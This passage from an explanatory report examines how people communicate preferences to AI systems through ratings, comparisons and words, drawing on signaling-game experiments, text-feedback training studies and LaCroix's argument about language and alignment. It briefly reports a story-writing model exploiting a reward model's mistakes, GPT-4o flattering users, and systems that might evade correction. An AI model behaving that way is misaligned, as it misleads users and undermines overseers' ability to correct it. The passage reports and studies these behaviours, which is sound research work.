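The instruction is best if she visits no other patch, but it rarely helps later because only a third of patches contain a spotted red mushroom. If she visits one more patch, the guide should warn her about blue (0.5 + 0.96 = 1.46, against 1.29 for the message about green and 1.25 for the instruction). If she visits two or more, the guide should tell her about green, even though no green mushroom is in sight. Sumers and colleagues found the same shift from instructions to descriptions when they simulated all 84 possible patches. A forager who knew everything would average 1.75.

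A speaker who considers only the present choice may also choose a false message. In a patch with one red mushroom and two blue ones, the false message "red is worth 2" leads the forager to the red one, and so does the truth about blue. But in later patches the false message is worth 0 on average, while the true one is worth 0.96. In the 2021 simulations by Sumers and colleagues, speakers who tried to maximize the listener's reward from three objects sent true messages only 36 percent of the time. When they had to consider all nine objects, 53 percent of their messages were true, and the listener's average reward across situations rose from 0.52 to 0.95.

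The 2022 paper tested this on people. The 99 participants included in the analysis each advised 28 tourists, choosing every message from a menu. They mostly gave instructions to tourists who would visit a single patch and descriptions to those who would visit more. They also often chose a true description over an exaggerated one that would have steered the tourist better. Sumers and colleagues then compared how well different listeners could choose in future patches. One that took the messages literally earned 0.79 on average. One that also inferred how far ahead the speaker was looking earned 0.94, and two that assumed a fixed number of patches earned 0.83 and 0.91.

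An assistant that remembers its users also has to decide how widely their feedback applies. "Make it shorter" may apply to one answer or to all of them, while "I read these on my phone" is clearly meant to apply to later answers too.

Descriptions can also supply what comparisons leave out. Ana, who cares ten times as much about accuracy as about style, can tell the developer so in one sentence. That distinguishes her from Ben if she can give a reliable figure, which people find hard. But the game assumes that both sides already know what the words mean, so it shows what a shared language can do for a speaker but doesn't show how the two sides come to share it.

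### What people write when they can write anything

An older experiment let people use their own words. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), Sumers, Ho and colleagues put 208 people in pairs, each with a learner and a teacher. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect colored shapes, without knowing what each was worth. The teacher could see the values and afterward sent chat messages. Each pair played ten rounds.

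The researchers sorted the messages into three forms. Evaluative feedback, such as "good job," appeared in 63 percent of rounds. Descriptive feedback, such as "the light-blue squares are high valued," appeared in 34 percent, and imperative feedback, such as "top left would have been better," in only 6 percent. Teachers usually began with descriptions and turned to praise as the learner improved. Letting people write anything raises the limit on what they can convey, but many will use the text box mainly for messages close to a thumbs-up, as these teachers did.

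Sumers and colleagues then built three artificial learners and paired them with 148 new teachers. The literal learner worked out how positive a message was and what it was about. "Good job" counted in favor of whatever the robot had just collected, and "yellow is bad" counted against yellow. The pragmatic learner also assumed that a teacher who only mentions something, as in "pink circles," means it is good, and that whatever she doesn't mention matters less. The third was a small neural network trained on the earlier chats. The table shows the average score as a percentage of the highest possible.

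| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic | 42.8% |
| Human | 44.3% |

The human learners had an advantage because they could see their score. The pragmatic learner nearly matched them by using two rules of thumb about what people leave unsaid. Much of the information in the messages was therefore implied rather than stated.

When Sumers and colleagues gave the pragmatic learner only one form of feedback at a time, it scored 58 percent with descriptions, 50 percent with evaluations and 32 percent with imperatives. The low score for imperatives fits the mushroom example, since "top left would have been better" is of little use once the objects have moved. These learners relied on word lists and a tiny network, so their scores are only of historical interest. The mix of messages is a more lasting result because it reflects how people teach.

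### Critiques in the training of language models

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, arranges training methods by how much they compress a written critique. Some methods train the model on the full critique together with the corrected answer. Others reduce the critique to a single score, which carries no more information than a rating the person could have given by pressing a button.

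Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, measured how much the full text of feedback helps a model learn. A language model with 8 billion parameters attempted a problem, received a critique from a much larger model and tried again. One method then trained it to give the improved answer at the first attempt, and another trained it to predict the critique. The table compares first attempts after training, made without a critique.

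| Task | Reward only | Reward only, critiques shown | Trained on revised answers | Trained to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest paths | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Math problems | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Writing (out of 10) | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Showing the model critiques while rewarding it in the usual way taught it to use a critique when it had one, but hardly changed its first attempts, made without one, at the puzzles and math problems in the table. Its first attempts improved under methods that made it learn the content of the critiques. When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, the method based on revised answers did worse.

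But the critic was a model almost thirty times the size of the learner, and its feedback may have included knowledge of how to solve the problems. The largest gains came on puzzles with one right answer, which doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. These results are good evidence that text can carry more information than a reward, but only weak evidence about how well people convey what they want.

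Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, chose tasks that depend more on taste. In one, a small model wrote short stories while a stronger model stood in for a human expert, writing a detailed assessment of each story and scoring it out of 100. Having a real expert judge every story would be too expensive, so they trained another small model to imitate the expert and used it to supply the rewards. With full assessments, the story-writing model eventually improved as much as if the expert had scored every story. With up to 20 times fewer expert judgments, it made about 80 percent of that improvement.

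They also trained an imitator on the scores alone, using as many stories as in their largest experiment with full assessments. After each update, the writer started exploiting the imitator's mistakes in fewer than 200 training steps, so its rewards went up while the expert's opinion of its stories went down. But assessments without scores worked as well as assessments with them.

The likely reason is that a score doesn't show which part of an answer earned it. In the earlier question about South Africa's president, a comment such as "at least this one has the right name" would have shown what the person cared about. However, Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and their expert was a language model, which probably explains its judgments more fully and consistently than a tired human rater would.

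*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained reward models to write critiques. Models that learned from human critiques used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, while those that learned only which answer was better used 1,633 and tended to produce stock phrases and minor complaints. This suggests that people's choices alone taught the models little about people's reasons, although a larger vocabulary doesn't make a critique correct.

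Feedback in words also carries a risk that ratings only partly share. According to *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, models trained on full critiques may learn to follow them even when the critiques are wrong. Users are the authority on whether an answer is too long, but not on whether a date is correct, and a model that treats both kinds of complaint alike will learn to give in when a user disputes a correct date.

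### LaCroix's argument that alignment needs language

If words are so much richer than ratings, perhaps nothing less will do. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that linguistic communication is a necessary condition for robust value alignment, meaning that without it we could not reliably get AI systems to pursue what people value in complex settings. He doesn't think it is sufficient. His main argument has three premises:

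1. Value alignment is a principal-agent problem. In such a problem one party, the principal, asks another, the agent, to act on her behalf.
2. Principal-agent problems are fundamentally about transferring information, not about conflicting values as such.
3. Language is a uniquely robust and flexible way of transferring information, because speakers can combine its parts to be as specific as they like.

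The first premise is fairly easy to accept, at least as a description of people who delegate tasks to AI systems. The argument depends mostly on the second, which LaCroix supports with two claims. He argues that conflict without hidden information is harmless, because a principal who knows everything the agent knows and does can write a contract that makes it act as she would. He also argues that hidden information does harm even without conflict. If one player thinks of a number and both win if the other guesses it, they can fail even though they want the same thing. He notes that simple signaling games have this structure.

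The second half of this defense is right, and most of this report's examples illustrate it. The first half depends on the contract, which controls an agent only if the principal can enforce it. The agent must have something to gain or lose and no way to escape the penalty. An employer can withhold a salary, but it is much less clear what a user could withhold from an AI system, or what a developer could do about a system capable of evading correction, even if everyone knew exactly what the system was going to do. LaCroix acknowledges that the result holds in an economic model and may not carry over to the real world.

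Conflict also limits what language can convey. In the earlier example of a chatbot's effort slider, replacing the slider with a text box wouldn't let the user convey any more in equilibrium, because she could exaggerate in English just as easily. In LaCroix's cases, the agent also holds much of the hidden information, such as information about its abilities or unobserved actions. Language helps the principal there only if the agent reports this information honestly, which again depends on the agent's values.

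In the third premise, "uniquely" is too strong, since well-chosen yes-or-no questions and choices between gambles can also identify a preference. LaCroix reasonably objects that observed behavior is ambiguous because many different goals could explain it, but choices are much less ambiguous when a developer has designed them to separate those goals. Language is clearly faster, as LaCroix himself points out when he contrasts the effort of working out someone's preferences by watching her with simply asking. His arguments support his weaker conclusion well, that language is highly valuable for alignment.

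His second argument starts from the failure of early AI, in which programmers wrote explicit rules for every situation. Machine learning did better, he suggests, because much human knowledge is intuitive and hard to put into rules. But he argues that developers still fix a system's objective in advance, so its "values" remain as rigid as the old rules, and only communication can make them flexible. If people can't state what they know about recognizing a face, though, they may not be able to state what they value in a poem or an apology either, which is a reason to expect instructions to fall short as the rules did.

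### What language models change

In 2024 LaCroix saw no grounds for optimism in large language models. He argued that they learn the form of language without its meaning, and that users project understanding onto them. But he allowed that a merely functional understanding might be enough to solve some alignment problems. Functional understanding is the right standard for a signaling game, because a signal's meaning there lies in how the two sides use it. If an assistant reliably gives a short answer with sources when someone asks for one, the convention works whether or not the assistant has an inner life.

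By that standard, language models now understand ordinary requests, and developers rely on this. Since October 2026, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave, has treated instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, which leaves room for cases where an instruction is a poor guide.

LaCroix also suggests that aligning suitably complex systems may be impossible if, as some researchers believe, a machine can master language only with roughly human-level intelligence. Developers would then have to build such a system before they had the means to align it. In practice, however, developers obtained models with a usable command of language while they could still retrain or withdraw them, as when OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

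The same case shows that understanding does not guarantee alignment. GPT-4o could have explained what flattery is and why a user might not want it, but it flattered people anyway because its training rewarded answers they liked. LaCroix's necessary condition does not address whether a model acts on what it understands.

### Vague words, missing words and merged words

Vague instructions lead to errors even when the receiver follows them as well as it can. If "short" could mean anything from 50 to 250 words, with every length equally likely, the assistant's best answer is 150 words long and misses by 50 words on average. The user can avoid this by asking for "about 80 words." But tact and warmth have no such unit, so a user who asks for "a bit warmer" may need several rounds before the assistant finds the right level.

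Some preferences are hard to put into words. A person may see at once that she prefers one of two opening paragraphs and have no idea why. A comparison can still record this preference, but asking for a reason may produce none, or a wrong one. If the tone bothered her but she complains about the length because length is easy to name, an assistant that trusts her explanation will shorten the next draft and keep the tone. It makes sense to collect both the choice and the comment, and to treat the comment as evidence about why she chose as she did, though neither can reveal a distinction she doesn't make herself.

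Finally, words are conventions too, and they can merge different preferences just as ratings do. Of the people who write "make it simpler," 90 percent may want easier vocabulary and the other 10 percent fewer steps. An assistant that learned the phrase from all of them will simplify the vocabulary and disappoint the minority, for the same reason that a pair of urn learners ignores a rare state.

Combining words makes such faults affect more requests. In the code with three positions and ten words in each, suppose all requests are equally common and the assistant can't tell two of the ten tones apart. This affects 200 of the 1,000 requests and lowers the success rate to 90 percent. With a thousand separate buttons, merging two preferences would lower it only to 99.9 percent. But correcting the one word repairs all 200 requests at once.

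Words also make the correction easier. A person stuck with the partial pooling code had no button that meant "from now on, 3 stands for C," but in a conversation she can write "by simpler I mean fewer steps," and both sides change the code together. She has to notice the misunderstanding first, though. If the assistant's answer is only slightly worse than the one she had in mind, she may accept it and never learn that the assistant misunderstood her.
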